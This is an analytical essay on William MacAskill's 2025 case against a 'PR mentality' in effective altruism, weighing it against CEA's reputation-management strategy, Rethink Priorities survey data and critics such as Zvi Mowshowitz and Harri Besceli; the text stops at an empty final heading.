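# William MacAskill's 2025 case against a "PR mentality" in effective altruism and AI strategy

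## What MacAskill argued and what he was reacting to

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find and act on the ways of doing the most good. People in the movement compare charities by what each dollar achieves and careers by how much they help others. They work on causes such as malaria prevention with bed nets, farm animal welfare, pandemic prevention and the risks of advanced AI. The moral philosopher William MacAskill co-founded the movement around 2010. He also co-founded several of its institutions, including Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge a share of their income to charity, 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). CEA runs EA's main conferences and online forum and has taken responsibility for EA's brand, meaning what outsiders associate with the name and how they feel about it.

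Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was one of the movement's largest donors. FTX failed in November 2022, a jury later convicted him of fraud, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Sam Harris and MacAskill discussed the affair in the podcast episode *Sam Bankman-Fried & Effective Altruism*, which was recorded before the sentencing and released after it. MacAskill had been Bankman-Fried's friend and had introduced him to EA, which he called "a matter of great shame" when speaking to Yascha Mounk in *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*.

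The FTX collapse measurably hurt EA. New Giving What We Can pledges fell from 1,600 in 2022 to 600 in 2023, according to MacAskill in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Some people also began to call themselves "EA-adjacent", a label for those who share EA's ideas or circles but don't call themselves effective altruists. In *jws's shortform*, looking back over a year of posts on the EA Forum, the pseudonymous writer jws saw many people "explicitly or implicitly abandoning the movement" and felt less attached to it too.

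MacAskill's *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) began as a memo for that year's Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for people who lead EA's community-building work, and he posted it on the EA Forum in October. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do almost any cognitive task about as well as a human expert. Most of the post concerns what EA should work on. MacAskill saw some colleagues treating EA as a legacy movement that could fade away now that AI safety had become its own field, and others wanting to return to global health and animal welfare. He proposed that EA keep its existing causes and also help the transition to a post-AGI society go well. That would mean work on questions few people study, such as what character AI systems should have, whether their welfare matters, and how to stop a small group from using AI to seize power. He suggested that causes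 outside EA's usual list might fill 30% or more of its teaching curriculum, and that the transition might take up about half of its online debate.

His remarks on publicity take up only a few paragraphs, but the proposal depends on them. Several of the new subjects sound odd to outsiders, and a movement that chose topics based on how they look would probably avoid them.

### The case against a PR mentality

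MacAskill uses "PR mentality" to mean judging communications by what is good for EA's brand. He would rather people asked which ideas are true, interesting, important and under-appreciated, and how to get those ideas out. He thinks the core of EA adopted the PR mentality after FTX and still has it. He names no organization and cites no statement that anyone softened or withheld, so readers who were not there have to rely on his word. His word is some evidence, since he has known the people involved for years.

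MacAskill's claim that the approach failed even as brand management also rests on impressions. He says the results of a couple of years of talk about improving the brand are a withering of online discussion and a wider belief that EA belongs to the past. He adds that the PR experts he has dealt with contributed little and made communication sound like PR, which puts almost everyone off. He offers no polling, no figures on Forum activity, and no estimate of how EA would have fared without the brand work. One reader who ran the post through an automated reviewing tool listed strong claims without matching evidence among the post's main limitations.

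It is also unclear that caution caused the withering. Elsewhere in the post, MacAskill reports that veteran EAs who now work on AI still love the movement but are busy, and that much of their analysis circulates in private documents and chat channels. An academic commented that serious EA writing had moved to magazines, podcasts and journals, where it gets more scrutiny and reaches more people. Either explanation would mean less serious writing on the Forum, even without a PR mentality.

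MacAskill's more serious charge is that brand thinking is "corrosive to EA's soul". He argues that once people stop concentrating on what is true, they will almost certainly believe wrong things and work on wrong things. He skips a step here, because a person can keep quiet about a belief in public and still act on it in private. A commenter under the post supplied the missing step, using animals of uncertain sentience as the example. People who think such animals matter may stay privately convinced, but if they all keep quiet, others never get the chance to form the belief or act on it, and those others' views on related questions suffer too. This mechanism is plausible, but neither MacAskill nor the commenter documents a case of it happening.

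MacAskill appeals to fat tails to explain why wrong beliefs can matter so much. In a fat-tailed distribution, a few items account for most of the total. If the good done by different projects follows that pattern, a slightly wrong choice between them can forgo much of the good. He writes that getting the focus a bit wrong can mean doing "10x less good" and can easily mean doing net harm. There is decent evidence for gaps of this size in global health. MacAskill told Mounk that the most effective programs in poor countries save a life for a few thousand dollars, while the US government is normally willing to spend millions. Nobody has comparable numbers for the newer AI causes, and "10x" is a possible loss with no estimate of how often it occurs. MacAskill made a milder claim in a comment replying to Nick Laing, who thought EA's practical work was going well. He said that poor priorities would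 lose "a meaningful %" of the possible impact, which could be far less than the 90% implied by "10x less good".

MacAskill argues that fast AI progress makes a wrong focus even more harmful. He thinks the next two decades will more likely than not bring more change and more intellectual development than the last couple of centuries did. In his view, AI systems will produce large amounts of new arguments and propaganda, and priorities that were right will become outdated. People who are not intent on working things out will miss the insight that should have changed their minds, or will refuse to enter areas outside the Overton window, the range of views that people can state in public without being dismissed as extreme. This argument rests on a forecast, but the forecast has some support. As he pointed out to Mounk, AI has progressed much faster than surveys of forecasters and AI researchers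 predicted. The argument depends on rapid change but not on a particular date for AGI, and in the post he allows a reasonable chance that better-than-human AI does not arrive within ten years.

MacAskill also thinks EA now has less to lose from candor, meaning saying publicly what one believes on matters that bear on the audience's decisions. EA was always going to be controversial, he says, because there is little point in promoting ideas that everyone already accepts. People once hoped that careful brand management could make almost everybody like EA, but he says "that ship has sailed" after FTX and hostility from the left over EA's ties to billionaires, from the right over SB 1047 (a California AI safety bill), and from the technology industry after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Since EA will be controversial whatever it does, he thinks further controversy would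 do much less harm. His model is Peter Singer, the philosopher who has argued unpopular positions under his own name for decades.

These backlashes are public events, so this is the best-documented part of the passage. They show that EA already has enemies, but MacAskill's own list gives some reason to doubt that one more controversy would do little harm. The left, the right and the technology industry objected to different things, so a new dispute can still alienate people whom earlier ones had not. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Variously Effective Altruism*, thought the brand's toxicity was the obvious objection to MacAskill's plan.

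### Limits and advice

MacAskill's position is narrower than the phrase "PR mentality" might suggest. He calls the aftermath of FTX an extremely difficult time and does not claim to know what the right decisions were. He objects that a habit formed in that emergency outlasted it. He also rejects contrarianism meant to provoke, and he supports choosing words carefully. In his view, a writer who wants the truth can still consider how readers will take a phrase, address misunderstandings early and present an idea in its best light.

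The commenter who raised the animal example said that some listeners may hear "extinction from AI" as a figure of speech for job losses, and that EA does too little testing of how people understand such phrases. MacAskill agreed and said it was a mistake to treat that sort of care as an excessive focus on PR.

MacAskill accepts part of what communicators mean by messaging discipline, which covers both how to word things and what to leave out. He objects when people decide what to leave out based on concern for the brand. He does not discuss the harder case where a speaker omits a true and relevant belief because it would distract the audience from something more important.

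His practical advice is mostly for experienced people. He wants someone to "harangue" them (he later explained that the word was a joke) into discussing EA when they appear on podcasts, posting on the Forum and being open about their EA affiliation. He thinks organizers should tell them that the aim is to engage with ideas, that nobody expects them to follow a party line, and that they can stop worrying about possible bad press. He thought such people could not tell whether CEA even wanted them to speak up. He thinks there is a really big gap between someone who does two podcasts or blog posts a year on EA and someone who does none.

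MacAskill spoke more sharply to EA's communicators, who he sensed wanted to play down the movement's focus on AI. He thought this was wrong because AI matters so much, and a missed opportunity because EAs had been early to the most important trend of their generation.

Some readers took the advice immediately, including one who put effective altruism back in their Twitter bio and credited both MacAskill and Alix Pham, whose earlier post had urged people to own their affiliation. Pham commented that people distancing themselves from effective altruism was hurting the movement, but acknowledged that speaking up takes time that currently seems better spent on direct AI safety work. Another commenter found Forum posting and conferences draining, and preferred creating dedicated public engagement roles to pulling specialists away from their jobs.

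### When candor is worth its price

A small calculation shows what his argument needs. It is an illustration, and the numbers are not MacAskill's. Score an organization's work at 1 when it has all its present supporters and the right focus. Suppose candor loses it 20% of those supporters but keeps the focus right, so that its work is worth 0.8. Suppose caution keeps every supporter but carries a probability *p* of a focus one-tenth as valuable. The expected worth of caution is then

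(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 0.1 = 1 − 0.9*p*.

Candor wins when 0.8 is greater than 1 − 0.9*p*, which happens once *p* exceeds 0.2/0.9, or about 22%. More generally, if candor loses a share *s* of supporters and the mistaken focus is worth *k*, the threshold is *s*/(1 − *k*). It moves a lot with the inputs:

| Supporters lost through candor | Worth of the mistaken focus | Candor wins if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
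| 20% | 0.1 | 22% |
| 20% | 0.7 | 67% |
| 20% | −0.5 (active harm) | 13% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 56% |
| 5% | 0.1 | 6% |

Every input is open to dispute. MacAskill would put the loss of supporters low, since he thinks EA is controversial anyway and expects a healthier culture to help growth. Someone responsible for donors or government contacts might put it much higher, and losing people with money or influence would do more damage than losing the same number of other supporters. The second row is closer to his "meaningful %" than to his "10x", and candor needs a much stronger case there. Nobody has measured *p*. The example also favors candor by assuming that frank people always pick the right focus. If they had a 10% chance of making the same mistake, the threshold in the first row would rise from 22% to about 30%.

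### What he has said since

MacAskill ended the October post by saying he planned to do roughly one podcast a month, plus a burst of appearances around the tenth-anniversary edition of his book *Doing Good Better*. He has broadly kept to this plan. He appeared on the Future of Life Institute's *We're Not Ready for AGI (with Will MacAskill)* (2025) in November, mostly to discuss his research on the long-term future, and talked about EA's recovery with Harris in *EA, AI, and the End of Work* (2026) the following March.

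In a conversation recorded on February 6, 2026, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asked MacAskill why anyone with an AI project should tie it to a brand that brings to mind Bankman-Fried and causes many people find strange, such as shrimp welfare. MacAskill answered that he was "not making a pitch or an argument about the brand at all". He had no attachment to the words "effective altruism" and did not mind how people described themselves. He said that he believes women should have the vote but does not call himself a suffragette. He cares about the mindset of trying to see the world accurately, weighing how many lives are at stake, and responding to how unusual the present moment is. He also called it "good and healthy" that fewer people now build an identity around EA.

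This is a change of emphasis from October, when he wanted veterans to be open about their affiliation and to feel something like a civic duty about it. The two positions are consistent if he always cared mainly about the ideas, and he can hardly tell people to stop thinking about the brand while insisting that they identify with it. But the February version gives less support to Pham's worry about dissociation, and it leaves open whether people whose views come from EA should tell their audiences so.

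In his interview with Wiblin, MacAskill still argued for an EA mindset in work on AI, but he did not use the phrase "PR mentality" when discussing EA. He also gave growth figures that bear on his earlier claim that brand work had achieved nothing. CEA's main measures were rising about 20% a year, and money moved to effective charities had risen in a year from about $1.2 or $1.3 billion to probably $1.8 billion, pending final numbers. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), which summarises the interview, adds that Giving What We Can had passed 10,000 pledgers. MacAskill distinguished this growth from EA's standing online, which he described as quieter and less flashy. His October complaint was mainly about that online standing, so the two accounts are compatible. Still, growth of 20% a year is progress over the period, and he credited neither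 the brand work nor its critics with the recovery.

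## The case for managing reputation

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) published the main defense of work on EA's brand in March 2025, seven months before MacAskill's post, as part of its strategy for 2025 and 2026. Zach Robinson, its chief executive, wrote that EA, including CEA, had put too little into communicating with outsiders. He argued that because EA had seldom promoted or defended itself, critics had defined it, and its good work had not protected its reputation from FTX and other bad press. He ranked the brand and EA's dependence on one dominant source of funding among the movement's biggest bottlenecks.

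Robinson thinks a stable reputation helps EA reach donors and recruits, keeps up morale, and lets EAs do important work elsewhere "without needing to hide or disguise their ideas or associations". The last benefit is the best reply to MacAskill, because hiding is what he complains about. A civil servant who expects the EA label to damage her career has a reason to keep quiet, and telling her to be brave doesn't remove it. If brand work makes the label less damaging, more people can be open about their views without hurting their careers.

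Robinson and MacAskill both reject the posture EA took after FTX, which Robinson called a "defensive crouch". MacAskill wants speakers to stop asking what is good for the brand, but CEA wants a larger communications team to handle media relations, marketing and content, with honest and positive messages. It would consider the work successful if public perceptions improved, coverage became more favorable and people became more willing to associate with EA.

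CEA's strategy does not require anyone to withhold a belief. The two approaches differ when a true and important statement would make EA look worse, and "honest and positive" gives a spokesperson little guidance in that case. CEA lists damage to the community's culture and thinking among the risks of growth. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill welcomed the recent focus on growth but thought that improving EA's culture would now do more good than adding people and money.

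### Reputation in expected-value estimates

Some defenders go further and argue that ignoring reputation is bad reasoning by EA's own standards. EAs often compare actions by expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. In December 2022, a month after FTX failed, EA Forum users were arguing about Wytham Abbey, an expensive conference venue held by CEA's parent charity, and some thought appearances shouldn't affect such decisions.

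The pseudonymous freedomandutility (2022) argued in *You should factor optics into EV calculations* that EAs should include appearances when estimating an action's expected value, because they affect how many people join EA, what sort of people they are, and whether governments listen to it. These effects are hard to predict, but so are most of the effects that EAs estimate outside global health. One could separately estimate how many people will hear about an action, what share of them will think worse of EA as a result, and what share of those would otherwise have become involved.

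An invented example shows this method's appeal and its weakness. If a million people hear of a purchase, 5% of them think worse of EA, and one in a thousand of those would otherwise have joined, EA loses 50 people. If each of the three inputs could be three times too high or too low, the loss could be anywhere from about 2 people to 1,350. Someone who dreads criticism can therefore reach a large estimate from assumptions that each look reasonable.

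Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, made that objection in the discussion under the post. He accepted that optics sometimes matter, but argued that people overestimate the harm of criticism and underestimate the harm of caring less about truth because they want to be popular and fit in. He particularly distrusted the argument that even a 0.1% chance of terrible publicity rules out an action. He thought people who reason this way focus on one vivid disaster and miss others, such as the harm of looking more interested in style than substance. When freedomandutility suggested giving optics less weight instead, Nanda replied that people find it very hard to correct for their biases, even ones they know about, and that "don't overthink optics" was an easier rule to follow.

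Another commenter, lincolnq, thought optics were too chaotic to predict. A grand venue might persuade important people to take EA seriously, or it might convince them that EA wastes money. A commenter called Jason gave the best answer to this. He pointed out that a conference does no direct good, and that its value lies in what attendees later think and do, which is also hard to predict. It is therefore inconsistent to count the reactions one hopes for but dismiss the unwelcome ones as "optics".

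Jason's point also applies to MacAskill's proposal, since a frank podcast does good only through its listeners. But a calculation like freedomandutility's leaves out the loss that worries MacAskill most, the ideas that people never raise. A complete estimate would need a figure for that loss too, and it would be at least as uncertain as the others. Effective Ventures, the parent charity, decided to sell the venue after input from the project's major donors and completed the sale in November 2025, but the sale does not settle the argument.

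### Films and television

Outsiders will also tell stories about EA whether or not it takes part. *EA needs organic optics not no optics* (2025), a Forum post by someone with a background in psychology and branding, appeared six days after MacAskill's. It warned that EA could be ridiculed because of Netflix's *The Altruists*, a drama about FTX, and *Artificial*, Luca Guadagnino's film about the OpenAI board's firing of Sam Altman. Donors, students and politicians might then be unable to take EA seriously. The post recommended putting a human face on the movement and explaining clearly what EA is, which it said CEA had begun to do well. A commenter called Igor added that people make sense of complicated things through stories, so a narrative will form anyway and EA does better to shape its own.

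This argument is sound but gives no guidance on what to do. The post also suggested that people portrayed in the films consider legal action to delay or block the films' release, though it acknowledged that even bad press draws attention to a film. It opposed tying EA more closely to AI safety because that would make the message less clear, so it conflicts with MacAskill's plan in substance as well as style.

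siobhanball, in *siobhanball's quick takes*, raised the Netflix series again on the Forum in 2026. She expected it to form many viewers' first impression of EA, and thought that silence might look evasive while a defensive reaction would make things worse. CEA's head of media relations replied that the team was already planning its response. Another reply cited MacAskill and distrusted anyone who tries to control their reputation, preferring to live by EA's principles and let its reputation follow over time. Someone else doubted that a Netflix show would have much effect on EA at all.

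The Netflix drama *The Altruists* premiered on November 19, 2026, according to TV Guide's *The Altruists Review*. Berman (2026), in *The Altruists Rewrites the FTX Collapse as an Implausible Dangerous Liaisons*, objected that it blames a toxic romance for the collapse. Roberts (2026), in *Obamas' Netflix drama 'The Altruists' turns Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud into a love story*, reported complaints that it uses anti-Chinese tropes to shift blame away from Bankman-Fried.

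Some coverage has again linked EA with Bankman-Fried, as siobhanball predicted. The Ringer's *The Philosophy of SBF* (2026) opens with him on the *80,000 Hours Podcast* in April 2022, explaining what follows from wanting to maximize one's impact on the world. It also discusses a forthcoming Amazon documentary. Any lasting effect on EA's image will take longer to appear.

### Suppressing ideas and testing words

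Suppressing an idea is different from testing how people understand the words for it, and separating the two resolves part of the disagreement. David Moss, who works on public-opinion surveys at the research organization Rethink Priorities, drew this distinction in a comment on MacAskill's post, and MacAskill agreed. Besides the worry that listeners take "extinction" to mean job losses, Moss mentioned that people may hear "AI safety" as a demand to stop all AI development. He complained that EAs usually settle such matters by intuition.

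Moss does testing for a living, so he has some interest in recommending it, but the distinction is sound. A rough way to apply it is to ask whether listeners end up with a more accurate idea of what the speaker believes. Replacing "extinction" with "the death of everyone" passes because it removes a misunderstanding. Describing work on the moral status of AI systems only as "responsible technology" fails, even if the phrase is true.

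Emphasis is harder to classify. An EA spokesperson with three minutes on television has to leave most things out, and might talk about malaria rather than digital minds to serve the audience, to protect EA's brand, or both. Organizations can't use a test of wording to decide which of their beliefs to talk about.

### Whether brand work has failed

MacAskill asked what a couple of years of talk about improving EA's brand had achieved. CEA's account suggests that people had talked about the problem more than they had worked on it. In 2024 CEA aimed much of its communication at people already in EA, and it began 2025 with one full-time communications employee. Robinson admitted in the March strategy that progress had been much slower than he wanted and that he had made important hiring mistakes.

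A year into the strategy, the Centre for Effective Altruism reported its results for 2025:

| | Goal for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People engaging with CEA's programs | Up 7.5–10% | Up 20–25% |
| Communications staff | From 1 to 7 | From 1 to 3 |
| EA's image among key outside audiences | Improve it | No impactful outcomes yet; signs of stability that CEA does not credit to itself |
| Network of public spokespeople | Build and support it | Limited, because coordination took too much staff time |

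CEA hired five communications people during the year and lost three. It blamed a small pool of suitable candidates, the demands of building a team from scratch, and the damaged brand, which made some candidates nervous. It relaunched EA's main website, started a campaign of personal stories about EAs, and increased its social media following by 15%, but it thought these efforts were unlikely to have measurably changed what the public knew or felt about EA.

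This policy seems to have been barely tried, rather than tried and found to fail. CEA had hardly started talking to outsiders when MacAskill wrote, and a team of three is a poor test of what seven could do. The slow start is still some evidence against the approach. CEA's total staff grew from 42 to 66 over the same year, so it could hire for other work, and the difficulty of staffing a communications team is a drawback of the approach. CEA also found that spokespeople needed a lot of coordination, which favors MacAskill's proposal that experienced EAs speak for themselves, since that needs much less.

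The growth figures are harder to interpret. CEA beat its targets while spending only 0.4% more on a like-for-like basis, through more events, a new career course, email marketing and better-run programs. Some of this was messaging work, which succeeded with people already within reach. CEA also expects growth to help the brand, since critics will struggle to call a growing movement dead. But if engagement can rise by a fifth in a year when outside brand work achieved little, EA's public image may limit growth less than the strategy assumed.

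### What Americans think of EA

The best evidence on EA's public image comes from Pulse, a survey of US adults by Rethink Priorities. The first wave, from July to September 2024, had 4,890 respondents, and the second, from February to April 2025, had about 5,600. Jamie E and Moss (2025) reported the second wave's results in *Wave 2 of Pulse*, weighting the sample to match the US population. Both waves came well after the FTX collapse, so comparing them cannot show how much the collapse damaged EA's image. The second wave also finished before most of CEA's work in 2025.

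Hardly anyone knows what EA is. About 12% of respondents said they had heard of it, but 8% said the same of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers made up. The researchers also asked respondents to explain EA in their own words, and estimated that between 1% and 2% had some real awareness of it, or less than 1% by a stricter standard. These levels had not reliably changed since 2024. Respondents recognized MacAskill's name about as often as a made-up one.

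Among those who knew of EA, 65–70% felt at least slightly positive about it and 20–28% felt negative. That is a better reputation than talk of a toxic brand suggests. But only 1–2% of the 5,600 respondents knew of EA, or about 56 to 112 people before weighting. Jamie E and Moss found no reliable change in these attitudes since 2024, though with so few people they could easily have missed a moderate change.

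FTX still seems to affect EA's reputation. On the stricter standard of awareness, people who had heard of FTX gave EA an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 among those who had not. Jamie E cautioned in the comments that telling more people about FTX would not necessarily turn them against EA, because some critics may have heard of EA only through the scandal. Awareness of FTX had fallen by three percentage points, to 16%, which helped EA, but a popular drama about FTX could reverse that decline.

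The researchers also showed a short description of EA to people who had never heard of it. 57% responded positively, 36% were neutral and 7% were negative. The description mentioned cost-effective charities, global poverty, factory farming and risks from AI, but not shrimp, digital minds or Bankman-Fried. The responses therefore measure the appeal of EA's core ideas, and are little evidence of how people would react to the stranger subjects that MacAskill wants EA to discuss.

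Responses to the description were slightly less positive than in 2024, with the largest drops among Republicans, older people and those with less education. These respondents did not know EA existed, so neither brand work nor candor is likely to have caused the decline.

### Whether further controversy is cheap

MacAskill thinks new controversy does little further harm because EA will be controversial whatever it does. Pulse suggests that this is true only among the few people who follow EA. Most Americans have no opinion of it yet, and CEA concluded from this that public feeling is far from "set in stone". On that view, EA has yet to make a first impression on most Americans and could still make a bad one. The same figures should also reassure people who worry about every podcast, since most of what EAs say will never reach the general public.

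A bad reputation is known to harm mainly recruitment and morale. CEA described a candidate who had been reluctant to apply for anything that would put EA on her resume. She changed her mind and applied to work at CEA after reading an April Fools' post in which a CEA employee made fun of people who call themselves EA-adjacent. This is one anecdote from an interested party, but the post, which was candid and funny, was among the most upvoted in the Forum's history and helped EA's reputation somewhat. Under MacAskill's post, a commenter called zdgroff described many uses of "EA-adjacent" as "farcical".

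This harm also came from a fraud, so FTX is a poor guide to how much harm an unpopular opinion would do. A better comparison is the Shrimp Welfare Project, a charity whose cause many people find comical. It appeared on *The Daily Show*, a satirical news program, and CEA advised it on the appearance. Nick Laing, replying to MacAskill, listed the episode among EA's recent successes. The charity presented its strange idea openly, with help from someone who knew about communications, the combination Moss recommends.

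National averages can hide reputational damage among the few people an organization depends on. A charity may need one large donor, and a policy group may need one official, whose opinion matters more than that of thousands of survey respondents. The partisan gap in Pulse also gives some reason for care. Among people new to EA, 67% of Democrats but only 50% of Republicans liked the description, and 10% of Republicans disliked it, compared with 4% of Democrats. MacAskill wrote that a "vibe shift", which he did not define, removes much of the downside of controversy. That may be true for a philosopher with a secure career and his own audience, but an organization that needs Republican votes has less room for error, and its staff have more reason to consider how a statement will sound before they make it.

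## Critics who say the fault lies deeper than publicity

Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with MacAskill that EA should stop doing PR, but thought MacAskill had noticed only part of the problem. In his November 2025 response, Mowshowitz wrote that EA had adopted the PR mentality long before FTX failed, and that this mentality shaped the movement's strategy as well as its public statements.

A little evidence supports the earlier date. Salon's *Selling "longtermism"* (2022), published two months before the FTX collapse, was a hostile commentary on longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. It called marketing, PR and brand management crucial to the longtermist movement and to MacAskill. An opponent's article is weak evidence of anyone's motives, but it shows that people were making the complaint before the FTX scandal.

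Mowshowitz's main charge is that EA asks what will bring in the most money, people and attention, and then mistakes these inputs for results. In his view they are costs, since people who give EA their time can't spend it on something else. He thinks organizations that concentrate on capturing resources end up treating outsiders in a calculating and hostile way. His examples were leading EAs' reviews of a book on AI risk and MacAskill's own post. The post praised the recent focus on growth, and Mowshowitz thought it still justified improving EA's culture in terms of inputs.

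This is somewhat unfair to MacAskill. A footnote to *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* separates inputs from results, using a formula from economics:

V = A × Kᵅ × L¹⁻ᵅ

V is the value EA produces, K is its money, L is its labor, and A is its culture, institutions and knowledge. The exponent α sets how much money matters relative to labor, and MacAskill guesses that it is below 0.5 for work on the long-term future. Money and labor count in this model only because they help produce V. He wants more work on A because improving it multiplies the effect of all the money and labor, both of which he expects to grow quickly.

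The formula also helps make Mowshowitz's worry precise. Suppose money and labor both grow by 20%, but the methods that attracted them make EA's culture worse. EA then does less good than before if A falls by more than about 17% (1 − 1/1.2). If returns diminish, so that 20% more money and labor would produce only 14% more value, a fall of more than about 12% is enough. These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody knows how to measure A. MacAskill warned that growth is seductive because it is easier to measure than culture, so he and Mowshowitz are closer on this than Mowshowitz suggested.

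*Whither cause prioritization and connection with the good?*, a post about EAs moving into AI safety, raised a similar concern that organizations which moderate their message to gain talent and influence will forget what they wanted the influence for. A commenter described three ways this could happen. An organization might keep putting off using its influence because it can always get more. It might hire well-connected outsiders who gradually change its culture, until the staff who cared most about its mission leave. Or its staff might keep seeking status, but in new circles that don't reward reducing the risk of human extinction. The commenter guessed that the last of these was the most common. These mechanisms are plausible, but the post illustrated its concern with a partly fictional retreat and described most of the compromises so far as reasonable.

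### Whether calculation caused the distrust

Mowshowitz thinks EA's bad reputation comes largely from its PR. He says EA's communication was calculated and people eventually noticed. He believes this made later attacks on EA, including some from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, much more effective. If he is right, better messaging of the same kind would make the problem worse.

He also blames EA's habit of making people who disagree feel like bad people, its handling of FTX, and its unpopular positions. He doesn't try to estimate how much each contributed. Rethink Priorities' Pulse survey counts against a broad version of his claim, since most of the few Americans who knew of EA liked it. His account may still be true of people in technology and politics who have dealt with EA closely, because a national survey reaches very few of them.

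Mowshowitz then asks why MacAskill would attach a distrusted name to politically sensitive work. Opponents already use "effective altruist" as an accusation, and several of MacAskill's proposed causes, such as preserving democracy and preventing AI-enabled coups, need support from people who might believe it. Mowshowitz thinks projects that carry the EA label should avoid areas where the label does harm. MacAskill had partly anticipated this objection. He admitted that nobody would design EA for these problems, but thought letting it evolve was more promising than starting a new movement.

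That is a good reason to use EA's people and habits of thought, but it doesn't show that the projects need EA's name. A group working on the risk of coups could recruit EAs and call itself something else, and MacAskill has since said he doesn't mind how people describe themselves. But if the group were evasive about where its staff and money came from, it would give people another reason for the distrust Mowshowitz describes.

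### Trust and brand

Harri Besceli worked on CEA's support for local groups from 2016 to 2021 and returned in 2025 as a manager of its EA Infrastructure Fund. In May 2026, two months after leaving, he published *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA*, which argued that CEA had treated the FTX scandal mainly as damage to EA's brand when the deeper damage was to trust. He thought people who lost trust in EA were at least partly right to do so, because many of its leaders had supported and celebrated Bankman-Fried.

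EA can explain itself better if people misunderstand it, but if they understand it and have good reasons for doubt, it has to become more trustworthy. For Besceli, that means working on governance, transparency, accountability and the quality of its internal reasoning. These remedies can conflict, since a full account of who vouched for Bankman-Fried, and why, might make EA more trustworthy but also produce weeks of bad headlines.

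Besceli accepts that EA also has a brand problem, and he praised CEA for publishing lessons from its time under Effective Ventures. But he thinks CEA puts growth and the brand first when it should put trust first. A commenter under MacAskill's post had complained that EA changed nothing after FTX and so gave them no reason to believe it wouldn't happen again. Shelby McIntyre, who worked at CEA for eight months in 2024 and 2025, replied under Besceli's post that she didn't know what else people expected of EA's leaders, and that at some point people have to accept that there was one bad actor and move on. Tristan Katz rejected most of Besceli's argument but wanted more accountability.

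Besceli also criticized CEA's aim of "honest and positive" messaging, asking what CEA would do when something true and relevant about EA isn't positive. He expects a positive narrative to drive away people who care more about truth, and to leave members with a false picture of their own community. He also dislikes having his impressions managed.

Félix Dorn, who works in communications, answered that newcomers want to know whether EA can help them have an impact and don't yet care about its flaws. He argued that messages for them must be simple to be heard, and that getting attention usually takes techniques such as social proof (showing that other people have joined). He is right that an introduction to EA shouldn't begin with a history of its failures. But a simple message can still include bad news. McIntyre mentioned that jobs at EA organizations are notoriously hard to get, and someone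 about to change careers needs to know that early.

### Growth and open questions

EAs often say that EA is a question, "How can I do the most good?", not an ideology. Besceli thinks recruitment targets have undermined this. His best evidence comes from CEA's Community Building Grants program, which he ran from 2018 to 2021. The program judged local groups mainly by case studies of members who had gone on to potentially high-impact jobs. Organizers therefore had a reason to push members toward jobs that CEA would recognize, even jobs that didn't suit them. Many organizers also gave career advice, and Besceli compared them to a university counselor whose own job depends on which careers students choose.

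He now thinks this way of judging groups was a mistake, but he doesn't know how much it changed the advice people received. An organizer from EA Lund commented that the group had pursued a range of goals for its members, regardless of what CEA preferred to fund. The incentive existed, but accounts from one manager and one organizer aren't enough to establish how often organizers gave in to it.

CEA still measures its growth partly by counting jobs. Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026), in *CEA is growing again*, explained that "Actualizing Impact", one of the upper tiers of CEA's growth model, consists of people who took part in its programs in the previous three years and now hold a high-impact job, according to public LinkedIn data. Someone has to decide beforehand which jobs qualify, so a member who follows the standard advice without thinking will count, but one who thinks carefully and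 chooses an unusual path may not. Li and colleagues acknowledged that the measure misses donations and less obvious roles, and said they also use qualitative judgment. They left the Community Building Grants program out of the model, partly because its data were poor.

Jessica McCurdy, who leads CEA's growth work, replied to Besceli that there are "real opportunity costs in either direction". She agreed that EA's openness matters, but argued that questions help only if people act on them, and that CEA needs metrics to tell whether they do. McCurdy accepted that every metric can distort behavior, and asked for evidence of places where CEA was harming the community. The philosopher Richard Y Chappell argued more forcefully for growth, writing that missing out on it would be extremely bad if EA is working well.

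Katz thought it was fine for organizers to teach EA's usual answers, as a science teacher explains how cells work while encouraging students to ask questions. When another commenter asked whether EA's answers were as certain as cell biology, he said economics or conservation biology might be a better comparison. A third commenter, Arepo, objected that the arguments about risks to humanity's future fell far short of the standard of economics. It seems reasonable to teach each conclusion with as much confidence as the evidence allows, but a target that counts only particular jobs rewards organizers for sounding more confident than that.

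### Whether EA is in decline

Besceli thinks EA is dying as an intellectual project even as its numbers grow. He cited a 2022 Twitter poll in which 70% of respondents called EA an ideology, and said that none of the experienced EAs he knows belongs to a local group and few use the Forum. The replies were equally anecdotal. Katz gave this evidence little weight because the long-time EAs he knows still identify with the movement. Arden Koehler saw a quiet period after FTX and then a recovery, with experienced EAs still working on important problems and discussing how to do good, just not on the Forum.

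Koehler did accept that EA now feels less like an open question, because people who expect powerful AI soon feel they have less time for debate. She thought this was a legitimate response. Besceli's complaint therefore depends partly on how much time EAs have to explore before they must act.

CEA's figures for the Forum partly support Besceli. The number of people who read at least 20 posts and wrote a post or comment stayed flat, at 1,809 in 2024 and 1,798 in 2025, while engagement with CEA's programs as a whole grew quickly. Li and colleagues counted this as an improvement after two years of decline, achieved with less than half the staff time. The figures don't measure the quality of the discussion or how much of it had moved elsewhere.

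James Herbert argued that the 2024 EA survey was better evidence than anyone's impressions. Overall satisfaction with the community had stayed stable, and newer and older members were about equally likely to expect to stay. Older members were less satisfied, as Besceli would predict. But another commenter, Fran, noted that CEA's chief executive arrived only in February 2024 and that its growth strategy came 6 to 12 months later, so we can't judge the strategy's effects from the survey. The survey also probably missed many of the people who had already left, which would make the community look healthier than it was.

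### An unfavorable finding

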